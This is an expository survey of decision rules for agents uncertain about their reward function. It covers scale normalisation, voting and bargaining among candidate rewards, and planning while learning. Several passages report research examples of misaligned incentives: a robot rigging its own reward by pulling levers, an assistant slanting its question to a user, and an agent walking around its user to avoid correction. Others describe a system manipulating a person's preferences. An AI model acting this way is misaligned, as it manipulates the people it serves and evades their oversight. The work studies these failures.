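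Pitis proves that no method of merging objectives into a single ranking independent of the past can meet all of the following conditions. The ranking must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rank options equally when they are equally good under every objective, and be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. The method must also work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. One step into the future multiplies the value of objective i by its own discount factor γᵢ and the value of the merged objective by a common factor γ. If the weights wᵢ on the objectives are the same before and after the step, then wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ for every i, so all the discount factors must be equal.

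Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work at once is then worth 2.70, and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It only has to remember one extra number per objective. Pitis has some reservations about this solution because it lets the first day's preferences decide all later choices. He proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades, though this makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

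Candidate reward functions, like work and play, can differ in how heavily they discount the future, since the same observations may suggest a thrifty user who plans years ahead or a hurried one who plans days ahead. Suppose R_cheap has a weight of 0.45 and a discount factor of 0.9, while R_fast has a weight of 0.55 and a discount factor of 0.5. After one step, discounting reduces the weights to 0.405 and 0.275. R_cheap now has the larger weight, although the assistant has learned nothing about the user and still considers R_fast more likely to be right.

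## How can reward functions measured on different scales be weighed?

An agent that averages needs a weight for each reward function, and Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. Credences only partly determine them, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number changes none of the preferences it expresses but can change the average. If we multiply R_fast by ten, flight B averages 0.55 × 60 = 33, against 20.8 for D, 19.2 for C and 4.5 for A. The expected-reward rule then selects the flight instead of the night coach, A. A factor of 1.1 is enough to change the selection from A to C.

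Minimax regret and maximin also compare numbers across the two columns, so the factor of ten changes their choices too, from C to B for minimax regret and from D to C for maximin. An agent that follows only the most probable reward function makes no such comparison, so it still books B.

For an agent that averages over reward functions, doubling R_fast's returns has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds on R_fast. A carefully estimated credence of 0.55 is therefore of little use if the units are arbitrary. The travel table is based on the assumption that a point has the same value on both scales, and several proposals try to replace that assumption with a rule for comparing them.

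### Putting the reward functions on a common scale

The simplest proposals divide each reward function by some measure of its spread and then average as before. Policy π scores

V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Gᵢ(π) / sᵢ,

where pᵢ is the credence in candidate i, Gᵢ(π) is the policy's return under it and sᵢ is the divisor. Three divisors are common:

- Range normalisation: sᵢ = max Gᵢ − min Gᵢ.
- Variance normalisation: sᵢ = the standard deviation of Gᵢ, which gives every candidate a variance of 1.
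- Mean-max normalisation: sᵢ = max Gᵢ − mean Gᵢ.

The maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation are calculated over the available policies. Multiplying a reward function by ten also multiplies its divisor by ten, so the score stays the same. Armstrong compares these methods in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and finds mean-max the most appealing. An agent with a single goal tries to improve the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best achievable, and mean-max counts that improvement as one unit for every reward function. The range, which is the maximum minus the minimum, also includes the distance down to the worst possible policy, which no sensible agent would follow.

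All three methods pick B on the travel table, though under range normalisation B only narrowly beats C, by 0.55 to 0.545. Now suppose we add a tour bus, F, which costs as much as the flight and takes longer than the night coach, for returns of (0, −6). The assistant would never book it, but it doubles the range of R_fast from 6 to 12 and so halves the value of every point of speed. A still scores 0.45, but C falls to 0.4075 and B to 0.275, so the assistant now picks A, the night coach.

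| Method | Divisors for R_cheap, R_fast | Choice | Divisors with F on the list | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | A | 1, 1 | A |
| Range | 10, 6 | B | 10, 12 | A |
| Variance | 3.65, 2.13 | B | 3.80, 4.12 | A |
| Mean-max | 5.13, 2.88 | B | 6.10, 4.70 | C |

Minimax regret at least needed an attractive new option before it changed its choice. Here a useless one does it.

Normalising separately over each menu of options can produce cyclic choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical paper on uncertainty between moral theories, proves this with three theories. The first has a credence of 0.4 and ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst. The second has a credence of 0.3 and ranks them A, C, B, and the third also has 0.3 and ranks them B, A, C. When only two options are available, normalising gives each theory's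 favourite a 1 and the other option a 0, so the agent chooses the option whose supporting theories have the higher total credence. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

The paper therefore argues for normalising once, over all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighting each by the probability the agent gave it before seeing any evidence. This removes the cycles and lets a decision matter more under one theory than under another. It also requires a probability distribution over every possible menu of options, which would be hard to use in practice, according to the paper.

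The choice of divisor matters as well. Range normalisation depends only on a theory's highest and lowest values, which can cause problems. In an example from the same paper, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The absolutist theory puts almost every act at one of two levels, so a single lie spans its whole range. After range normalisation, a lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Variance normalisation gives such two-level theories less weight. The paper supports variance normalisation with a geometric argument. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If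 we use ordinary straight-line distance, this is the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. But a distance that counts only the largest deviation would support range normalisation instead.

Armstrong found an advantage of using the range. Adding an exact copy of an existing policy shifts the mean and variance but not the maximum or minimum. If the travel site lists the night coach twice, the choice under mean-max changes from B to C. In a later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date*, he replaced the random policy with a "random dictator", which draws a reward function according to the credences and follows its best policy. Each function is then divided by the gap between its best return and its return under the random dictator. In the travel example the gaps are 5.5 and 2.7, and the choice is B, with or without the tour bus or a second listing of the coach.

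This repair counts credence twice, as Armstrong recognised. The lottery scores well on a likely reward function, so that function's gap is small, and dividing by the gap raises its weight further. Suppose two reward functions have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and the difference in reward between a function's own best policy and the other's is the same for both. Their gaps are then 0.1 and 0.9 of that difference, so the first function gets 81 times the weight of the second instead of nine times.

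Similar methods are used to train language models. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's mean from its total reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the total combines several rewards, the one with the largest scale can dominate. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this with two rewards and found that one dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them. This is variance normalisation with the sampled responses as the menu, so the weighting depends on which responses are sampled. If one reward hardly varies within a group, dividing by its standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly.

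### Letting the reward functions vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting methods on trained agents. The methods weighed moral theories, each of which had a fixed credence and, like a reward function, assigned a number to every step. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counted only the harm the agent itself caused. The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people and the agent can throw a switch to divert it towards one bystander.

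Averaging reward functions can lead to a different choice when only the scale of one of them changes. Ecoffet and Lehman gave switching a deontological value of −1 in one test and −10 in another, with 0 for doing nothing in both. The two versions express the same preferences. With equal credences and five people on the track, switching saves a net four lives on the utilitarian count, so averaging favors switching in the first test but not in the second.

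They proposed instead that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it, not on its scale. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a separate neural network that casts votes for or against actions, and every network has the same budget of votes for an episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training pushes the networks towards a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes.

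The networks learned to vote tactically. With only one decision to make, each used its whole voting budget on the action its theory ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won whether X was 2 or 10. Stakes began to affect the outcome when an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, because a network could then gain by saving votes for the second. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert the trolley, even though this looks like a sensible compromise when X is large and the credences are close. Training was also often unstable.

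Variance voting prevents tactics by computing the votes from the theories' actual values. In state s the agent takes the action a that maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total value the theory expects after action a, μᵢ(s) is its average over the actions available in s, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. The variance σᵢ² is an average over all the states the agent encounters, so an episode with ten people on the track can count for more than one with two. This method responded to the stakes and chose the compromise.

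The values Qᵢ have to be computed for an agent that will keep following the compromise policy. Ecoffet and Lehman showed why with an example in which the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Ordinary Q-learning computes each theory's values as if the agent would follow that theory at every later step. With these values, the agent often lied to the guard and then did not push the man, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism.

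Variance voting failed when a "doomsday" action was added that both theories rate worst, at −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but in many cases it stopped throwing the switch and did nothing. This happened because adding doomsday weakened the utilitarian theory's votes on the other actions much more than the deontological theory's. If we treat the episode as one decision with X drawn evenly between 1 and 10, the standard deviation of the utilitarian values rises from about 2.6 to 140, which divides that theory's votes on the other actions by 54. The deontological figure rises only from 0.5 to 4.5, a factor of nine. Nash voting did not have this problem. Deleting options that every theory rates worst would help here, but the option would return if a third theory, even one with a minute credence, favored doomsday.

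Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once, in toy worlds, so their results show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often. They doubt that a flawless method exists. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything. Choosing by lottery avoids the theorem. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives each of several people an equal share of the probability to place on their favourite option. Ecoffet and Lehman reject such lotteries for uncertainty about what is right, because an agent that drew often enough would eventually act on a theory that favours shutting down the internet for ever, even if its credence in that theory were only 0.1%.

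### Bargaining and ranking whole policies

Bargaining theory offers a rule that needs no common scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) draws on a classical result about parties whose units and zero points are all arbitrary. Under standard axioms, a ranking based on each party's gain over a baseline must follow a weighted product,

(G₁(π) − d₁)^w₁ × … × (Gₙ(π) − dₙ)^wₙ,

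where dᵢ is the baseline return for party i and every gain is positive. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises such a product. With a baseline of zero and the credences as weights, C scores 4.10 and D 3.5, while A and B earn nothing under one of the functions and score zero. Multiplying R_fast by ten multiplies every score by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and C still wins. If the assistant may randomise, it does slightly better by choosing C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

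The choice now depends on the baseline, as it previously depended on the scale. If the baseline is the worst return on the menu, adding the tour bus lowers it to −6 under R_fast, and A overtakes C by 7.55 to 7.50. A baseline set independently of the menu, such as the return if the assistant books nothing, would avoid this. The rule would still violate independence, because the product of expected returns for a gamble doesn't generally equal the probability-weighted average of the products for its outcomes, as expected utility requires.

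In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use only the order in which each reward function ranks the policies. They adapt the Borda count, in which a voter gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. An agent has too many policies to list, so they measure volume instead. Each policy, including those that randomise, corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and together these points form a many-sided solid. A policy's score under one reward function is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies that rank below it.

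A policy is q-quantile fair if every reward function ranks it at least as high as a fraction q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues use the solid to prove that some policy always achieves q = 1/e, about 37%, however many reward functions there are. The solid's centre of mass is such a policy, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The centre doesn't depend on the reward functions and may be a poor choice, so their algorithm searches for the highest q available. The search is fast if the volumes are known, whereas some of the voting rules are NP-hard to compute.

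One test of the rules used a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. In one scenario, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the penalties for incidents had randomly drawn scales. Maximising the sum of returns gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. The Borda count and the quantile method each gave about 0.02. However, the index compares people's returns after rescaling each person's returns to run from 0 to 1, so the measure of success itself includes range normalisation.

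Ranking policies also leaves the choice dependent on which options are listed. With the four travel policies, a Borda count weighted by credence picks B with 1.65 points. Adding the tour bus makes it pick D, which no weighted average of the two reward functions would select. If the count uses volumes, listing the coach twice doesn't affect the result, but a new option changes the shape of the solid and so can still change the choice.

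*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies social choice to policies that write a statement word by word. It looks for a policy in the core, meaning that no group of people has good reason to break away. Fairness guarantees make sense for people with different values, but it is less clear why an assistant should be fair to its guesses about one user. *Statistical normalization methods* raises this objection to its own approach and replies that, without some such rule, a theory with negligible credence could determine every decision by using enormous numbers.

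### Could the prior fix the scales?

Mathematically, the problem does not arise for a Bayesian learner, whose prior assigns credences to fully specified reward functions, numbers included. R_fast with a return of 6 for the flight and R_fast with a return of 60 are then different hypotheses, so the average is well defined and the learner avoids both menu dependence and cycles. But somebody has to choose the numbers, and the user's behaviour does not reveal them. If she is noisily rational, multiplying her reward function by ten and dividing her competence β by ten leaves the predicted bookings unchanged. Evidence can shift credence from R_cheap to R_fast, but it can't correct a bad choice of units unless the learner already knows β.

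A prior that looks neutral does not solve the problem, because it can still be biased towards some policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) examines a uniform distribution over all reward functions with bounded values and proves that, in some environments, more of these functions favour one policy than another.

Giving a dollar the same value under every theory, as a commenter on Armstrong's first post suggested, can lead to a different decision than giving an hour the same value, even when the hypotheses and credences are the same. Suppose the assistant thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth $5 or $50 to the user, and she could save an hour for $20. Measured in dollars, an hour is worth $27.50 on average, so the assistant pays. Measured in hours, the $20 is worth either 4 hours or 0.4, an average of 2.2, so the assistant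 refuses to spend it to save one hour. The dollar also can't serve as the unit for a hypothesis like R_fast, under which money has no value.

Another option is to find a choice on which the candidate reward functions agree, and use it as an anchor by scaling them so that its stakes are equal under each. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts for values directly, or inferring a common scale from the actions they recommend under uncertainty. The result can depend heavily on the anchor. *Statistical normalization methods* compares average utilitarianism, which values average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which values the sum. In a world of billions, the total view dominates nearly every decision if the two are set to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, but the average view does if they are set to agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants. For the travel assistant, the anchor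 might be a night stranded at a station, but the assistant's designer would still have to judge whether that night is as bad for a thrifty user as for a hurried one.

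## How should the agent plan when its reward function will change as it learns?

As an agent learns, the weights it gives to the candidate reward functions change. When it plans ahead, it must therefore choose whether to use its current weights, the weights it will hold at each later step, or the weights it will hold at the end. It must also decide whether to count reward it has already earned. Neither choice would affect its behavior if it had one fixed reward function.

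*Reward function learning* (Armstrong, 2018) studies these choices with a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing. The robot starts in a central square, with two uncooked pizzas one square north and a splash of mud one square south. A lever one square west sets its reward function to R_wash, and a lever two squares east sets it to R_cook. The robot moves one square per turn. It cooks, washes or works a lever by entering the relevant square, and it switches itself off by walking into a wall.

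R_cook gives a reward of 0.5 for each pizza, and R_wash gives 0.5 for the mud. Both subtract 0.05 for every turn that leaves the robot switched on. The robot assigns each function a probability of 0.5 until it reaches a lever, and after that it is certain of the function that the last lever set.

### Judging the whole history at the end

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the quantity that such an agent should maximise. In slightly different notation, the value of a policy π after a history hₜ is

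V(π) = Σ P(hₙ | hₜ, π) × Σ P(R | hₙ) × [R(h₁) + … + R(hₙ)].

The first sum runs over the complete histories hₙ, and P(hₙ | hₜ, π) is the probability of hₙ given the history so far, hₜ, and the policy π. The second sum runs over the candidate reward functions, and P(R | hₙ) is the credence that the learning process gives to R once the history is complete. The bracket is the return of the entire history under R, including the steps already taken, where R(hᵢ) is the reward at step i.

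Suppose the travel assistant can ask the user what she cares about and rely on her answer. With probability 0.45 she says price, and the assistant books A for a return of 10. Otherwise it books B for a return of 6. The formula gives this plan 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6 = 7.8, while the best booking without asking averages 4.5, so the assistant asks.

The robot's best plan is to go north and cook, come back, go two squares east to the cooking lever, and walk into the wall. It ends up certain of R_cook, which gives 1 for the pizzas and deducts 0.2 for four turns, so the plan is worth 0.8. If the robot had switched itself off straight after cooking, its credences would have stayed even and the plan would have been worth only 0.45. The trip to the lever earns no reward, and its only purpose, as *Reward function learning* points out, is to justify the cooking after the fact. The learning process is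 riggable because the levers let the robot choose what it will "learn".

The formula also limits which training methods will work. When the robot cooks, it is still undecided between the two reward functions, so an algorithm such as Q-learning, which credits each action with the reward received at that step, would record 0.5 for the pizzas instead of 1. The robot has to wait until the episode ends to find out how much reward each action earned.

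### Three small changes to the formula

What the robot learns later changes how much its past actions count for, and a formula that sums reward only from the next step onward leaves this out. The omission is harmless for an agent with a fixed reward function, because nothing it does can change the reward from its past actions.

At the start there is no past, so the robot makes the same plan as before, worth 0.8. Once it has cooked and returned to the centre, the cooking no longer counts, so pulling the eastern lever would gain it nothing. Washing the mud and pulling the western lever to set the function to R_wash would now earn 0.35, in either order. If the robot washes first, the washing no longer counts either, so it leaves the western lever alone and switches itself off. It has then cooked and washed with even credences, for a total of 0.6. If it pulls the western lever first, it goes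 on to wash the mud, and the whole history is worth 0.25 under R_wash.

A robot that foresaw this could constrain its later self. It would first wash the mud, although R_cook gives no reward for that, so that its later self would have no reason to switch to R_wash. It would then set the eastern lever before cooking, because it would not bother to afterwards. This takes seven turns and earns 0.65.

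The second change replaces P(R | hₙ) with P(R | hₜ), the robot's present credences. Armstrong calls the result change-averse. To show the effect, he moves each lever into the room with its task, so that cooking sets the function to R_cook and washing sets it to R_wash. The robot plans to do both jobs, which its even credences value at 0.6. Once it has cooked, it is certain of R_cook, sees no point in washing, and stops. This history is worth 0.45 under the robot's initial credences and 0.95 under its final ones.

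A change-averse travel assistant that foresees its own updates avoids asking the user anything. Asking would lead to A with probability 0.45 and to B with probability 0.55. Under the assistant's current average of the candidate reward functions, asking is worth 3.84 and booking A at once is worth 4.5, so the assistant would give up as much as 0.66 points to avoid asking. An assistant that served only R_fast would give up 2.7 points, so averaging over both candidates reduces the problem but does not remove it.

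In the third version, the robot weights each reward by its credences when it receives that reward, so P(R | hₙ) becomes P(R | hᵢ). With the levers back in their original places, the robot goes east to set R_cook, returns to cook the pizzas for a full point, goes west to set R_wash, and washes the mud for another half point. After nine turns it has 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, more than it could expect under any other version. It always sets its reward function to reward whatever it is about to do. Under R_wash, the function it ends with, the same history is worth only 0.05.

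### Consistency over time and good learning

The whole-history formula keeps the robot consistent over time, so it still prefers its original plan after learning. The formula gives each complete history one fixed value, the return averaged using the final credences, and the agent maximises the expectation of that value throughout. The flipping robot is also consistent, because its reward at each step depends only on the history up to that step, which again gives each complete history a fixed value. The other two versions are inconsistent because the value they give a complete history changes over time.

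Consistency is therefore no evidence that an agent is learning. The flipping robot is always consistent, but it would fail any reasonable test of whether it learns what its owner wants.

The two consistent formulas lead to different behaviour only because the robot controls the levers. Suppose the eastern square instead contains the owner, who has already decided which job she wants done and will tell the robot if it asks. The robot's present credence in R_cook then equals its expected later credence, whatever it does. If it cooks before asking, the flipping formula gives it 0.5 for certain. The whole-history formula gives it 1 if she says cooking and 0 if she says washing, which also averages 0.5. The same argument applies to every future step. The two formulas may give different amounts for past steps, but no later action can change the difference, so *Reward function learning* concludes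 that both lead to the same behaviour.

Similar choices arise when an AI system changes a person's preferences instead of its own estimate of them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first value this at −100, but once converted he would value each further dose of influence at 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, as recommender systems trained on clicks roughly do, converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring every step by his final preferences doesn't protect him, because the system can influence those preferences and will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead.

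A system that scores outcomes by Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, however, the system keeps him one and brings him back if he drifts away. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives of this kind. Each either gave the system a reason to influence people in ways they might reject or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing.

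### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

An agent whose present and later standards disagree can plan in three ways:

- A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now, takes its first step, and then plans afresh, always assuming that it will stick to the latest plan.
- A sophisticated planner predicts what its later selves will choose, working backwards from the last decision, and picks the best plan that they will actually carry out.
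- A resolute planner keeps to the plan it chose at the start, like the agent that escaped the money pump.

The table gives the value of what the robot ends up doing, judged by the standard the robot had at the start. In the change-averse row, the levers are in the same rooms as the tasks.

| Formula | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, final credences | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
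| Future reward only | 0.6 or 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Present credences (change-averse) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Credences at each step (flipping) | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Foresight doesn't help the change-averse robot, because it can't do either job without setting the lever that makes it stop. When foresight does help, the robot still wastes several turns guarding against its future self.

Sophisticated planning is at least well defined. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents that change their plans because of how they discount the future, and proved that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it will do this. They treat the agent's later selves as other players in a game.

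Foresight can also make an agent harder to correct. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that judge the future by their present reward function. In its grid world, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent crosses her square. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would stop gathering rocks once corrected, so it walks around her and gathers rocks. The naive agent plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions, so it sees no reason to avoid her. She corrects it on its way, and it gathers diamonds.

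This advantage of naivety assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, an agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues do not declare either design better, because a sophisticated agent protects its reward function from accidents as well as from the user. They suggest that Q-learning may be naturally naive, and that some variants of SARSA, a closely related algorithm, may be naturally sophisticated.

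### Which kind of planning rescues maximin and minimax regret?

Maximin and minimax regret both violate independence. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) notes that such violations are reputed to cause inconsistency over time. The earlier money pump worked because the assistant that used maximin preferred one plan before the coin toss and another after it, although its rule had not changed.

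The same weakness affects learning. Suppose the user's answers are right nine times in ten, whichever reward function is correct, and asking costs half a point. If the assistant books A when she says price and B when she says speed, it earns 9 on average under R_cheap and 5.4 under R_fast, before the cost. Its worst return after the cost is 4.9, compared with 3.5 from booking D without asking, and no other plan has a better worst return unless the assistant randomises. But after she says price, R_fast is still possible, and A would earn 0 under it. Because maximin doesn't take credences into account, the assistant now prefers D, and it would also prefer D if she had said speed.

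The naive assistant asks, disregards the answer and books D, for a return of 3. The sophisticated assistant foresees this, doesn't ask, and gets 3.5. The resolute assistant asks and does what it planned, so its worst return is 4.9. Minimax regret follows the same pattern. Acting on the answer would cut the largest regret from 4 to 1.5, but once the assistant has the answer, the rule selects C again.

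An agent that follows the expected-reward rule needs no such resolve. After the user says price, the agent's credence in R_cheap rises to 0.88 and A remains the best booking. After she says speed, its credence in R_fast rises to 0.92 and B remains the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a general result that Good proved in 1967: an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision.

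Only resolute planning fully protects an agent whose decision rule violates independence. Sophisticated planning keeps the agent from paying for nothing, but makes it turn down useful questions. People seem able to plan resolutely. In an experiment by Hey, subjects made two successive decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Most behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic.

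The earlier objection to resolute choice still applies. The assistant books a night coach that its own rule now ranks below the express train, and it does so because of an answer the user might have given but didn't. Resolute choice also doesn't help an agent that learns badly. A robot that resolutely follows the flipping formula will still go back and forth between its levers.

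## What goes wrong when the agent can influence what it learns?

The robot with the levers goes wrong however well it plans, because its own actions determine what it will "learn". To study this fault separately from planning, Armstrong and colleagues give the agent the whole-history formula and ask which learning processes P(R | h), where h is a complete history, it can safely use.

Their main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask one parent and always believes the answer. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child earns 10 if it ends up with the banker reward function R_B and only 1 if it ends up with the doctor reward function R_D. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers that the mother and father would give. Whether believing the answer counts as learning depends on the child's prior, the probabilities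 it gives to the four environments before it asks.

### Three priors for one child

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and thinks that both careers are equally likely to be their choice. Either parent's answer then reveals a fact that the child had no part in. A learning process of this kind is uninfluenceable. Formally, each environment μ has fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for the reward functions, and the agent is only finding out which environment it is in:

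P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Now suppose that the parents have never discussed the matter, so all four pairs of answers have a probability of 1/4. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the answer in either direction. The process is unriggable. To define this, let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R be the average reward function that the agent holds after the complete history h. A learning process is unriggable if, after every partial history hₘ, the expectation

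Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. For this child it is (R_B + R_D)/2 before the question, whomever it plans to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected future credence in each environment equals its present credence, whatever it does. But an unriggable process can be influenceable, as in the example of the child with independent parents. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B, though the father may still favour either career. For the process to be uninfluenceable, every environment that is still possible would have to give R_B a probability of 1, including the one in which the father would say "doctor". If the child instead hears "doctor" from its father, it becomes certain of R_D, so by the same reasoning that environment would also have to give R_D a probability of 1, which is impossible.

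Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks its mother and gets 10 instead of 1.

The last two cases differ very little. If the child with independent parents could overhear its father before choosing whom to ask, it would ask its mother whenever he favoured medicine. The process would then be riggable, because the condition has to hold after every partial history. An agent that learns more about its teachers can therefore gain the power to influence what it learns from them.

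### What the agent will pay for a convenient answer

An agent can also influence what it learns by how it phrases its questions. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. The robot asks its supervisor a question phrased so that the answer will very probably be "paperclips".

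The travel assistant has a similar opportunity. If the user says "price" with probability p and the assistant books accordingly, the whole-history formula values the plan at 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. An honest question has p = 0.45 and is worth 7.8. A leading question that always produces the answer "price" is worth 10, so the assistant would give up to 2.2 points to ask it instead. But the leading question doesn't change what the user wants, so the night coach is still worth only 4.5 by the assistant's original credences.

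The assistant has an incentive to slant its question because the best booking earns 10 under one reward function and 6 under the other. If the two rewards were equal, it would gain nothing by doing so. The choice of units therefore matters here too, since multiplying R_fast by ten would make the assistant slant its question toward the answer "speed".

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose a policy that earns less than another policy under every candidate reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose that the parents are known to disagree as before, but asking the mother lowers the child's return by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks its mother, because that leads to R_B and a return of 9, while asking the father leads to R_D and a return of 1. Yet asking the father earns one point more under either reward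 function, with 10 instead of 9 under R_B and 1 instead of 0 under R_D.

An agent that maximises the whole-history value never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every candidate reward function, provided its learning process is unriggable. The proof is short for two candidates, R_B and R_D. Suppose policy X is certain to beat policy Y under both. Then each function has a threshold, g_B or g_D, that every possible outcome of X exceeds and every possible outcome of Y falls below. Let p be the agent's expected final credence in R_B. The value of X is above p × g_B + (1 − p) × g_D, and the value of Y is below the same expression. If the process is unriggable, p is the same for both policies, so X has the higher value and the agent will not choose Y. If the agent can shift p, each policy has its own p, and Y may have the higher value.

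Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process therefore need not cause this sacrifice with its original reward functions. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures. For example, a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. Adding the one-point penalty for asking the mother is a relabelling of the original example.

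The general construction of such a relabelling starts from the last point at which two actions, x and y, lead to different expected reward functions. After relabelling, the function expected after x gives 1 for x and 2 for y, while the function expected after y gives −1 for x and 0 for y. The agent expects 1 from taking x and 0 from taking y, so it takes x, although both functions rate y one point higher. The theorem does not imply that every riggable agent sacrifices reward in this way. The original child, who faces no penalty, sacrifices nothing. Whether an agent does so depends on the numbers in its reward functions, and the learning process does not prevent it.

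### Why an unriggable process can still be inverted

Armstrong and colleagues show the limits of unriggability with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. If it plays White, its reward function gives 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays Black, its reward function gives 0 if White wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

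Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a game deliberately is much easier than winning one. It then either plays White and is rewarded if White fails to win, or plays Black and is rewarded if White wins. The process is unriggable only because the coin is fair. If the agent had a 60% chance of playing White, the swap would lower the expected probability of the first reward function from 0.6 to 0.4, making the process riggable.

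Another theorem seems at first to remove the difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable learning. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every complete history, if we can enlarge the set of environments. The two processes then give every policy the same value, so they lead to the same behaviour.

In the example of the child with independent parents, the reward function starts as the average (R_B + R_D)/2, and each parent's opinion moves it by half the difference between R_B and R_D, towards the career that parent favours. If both favour banking, the result is 3/2 × R_B − 1/2 × R_D. If they disagree, the moves cancel and the result is the average. A child who hears its mother say "banker" doesn't know its father's opinion, which is equally likely to move the function either way. His contribution therefore averages to zero,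 and the child's expected reward function is exactly R_B, as under the original rule.

The general proof repeats this construction at every step and treats what the agent would have observed after each sequence of actions as a separate fact. This requires many environments, but there are usually enough. For example, with two possible actions and two possible observations per step, two steps allow 16 complete histories and 64 deterministic environments.

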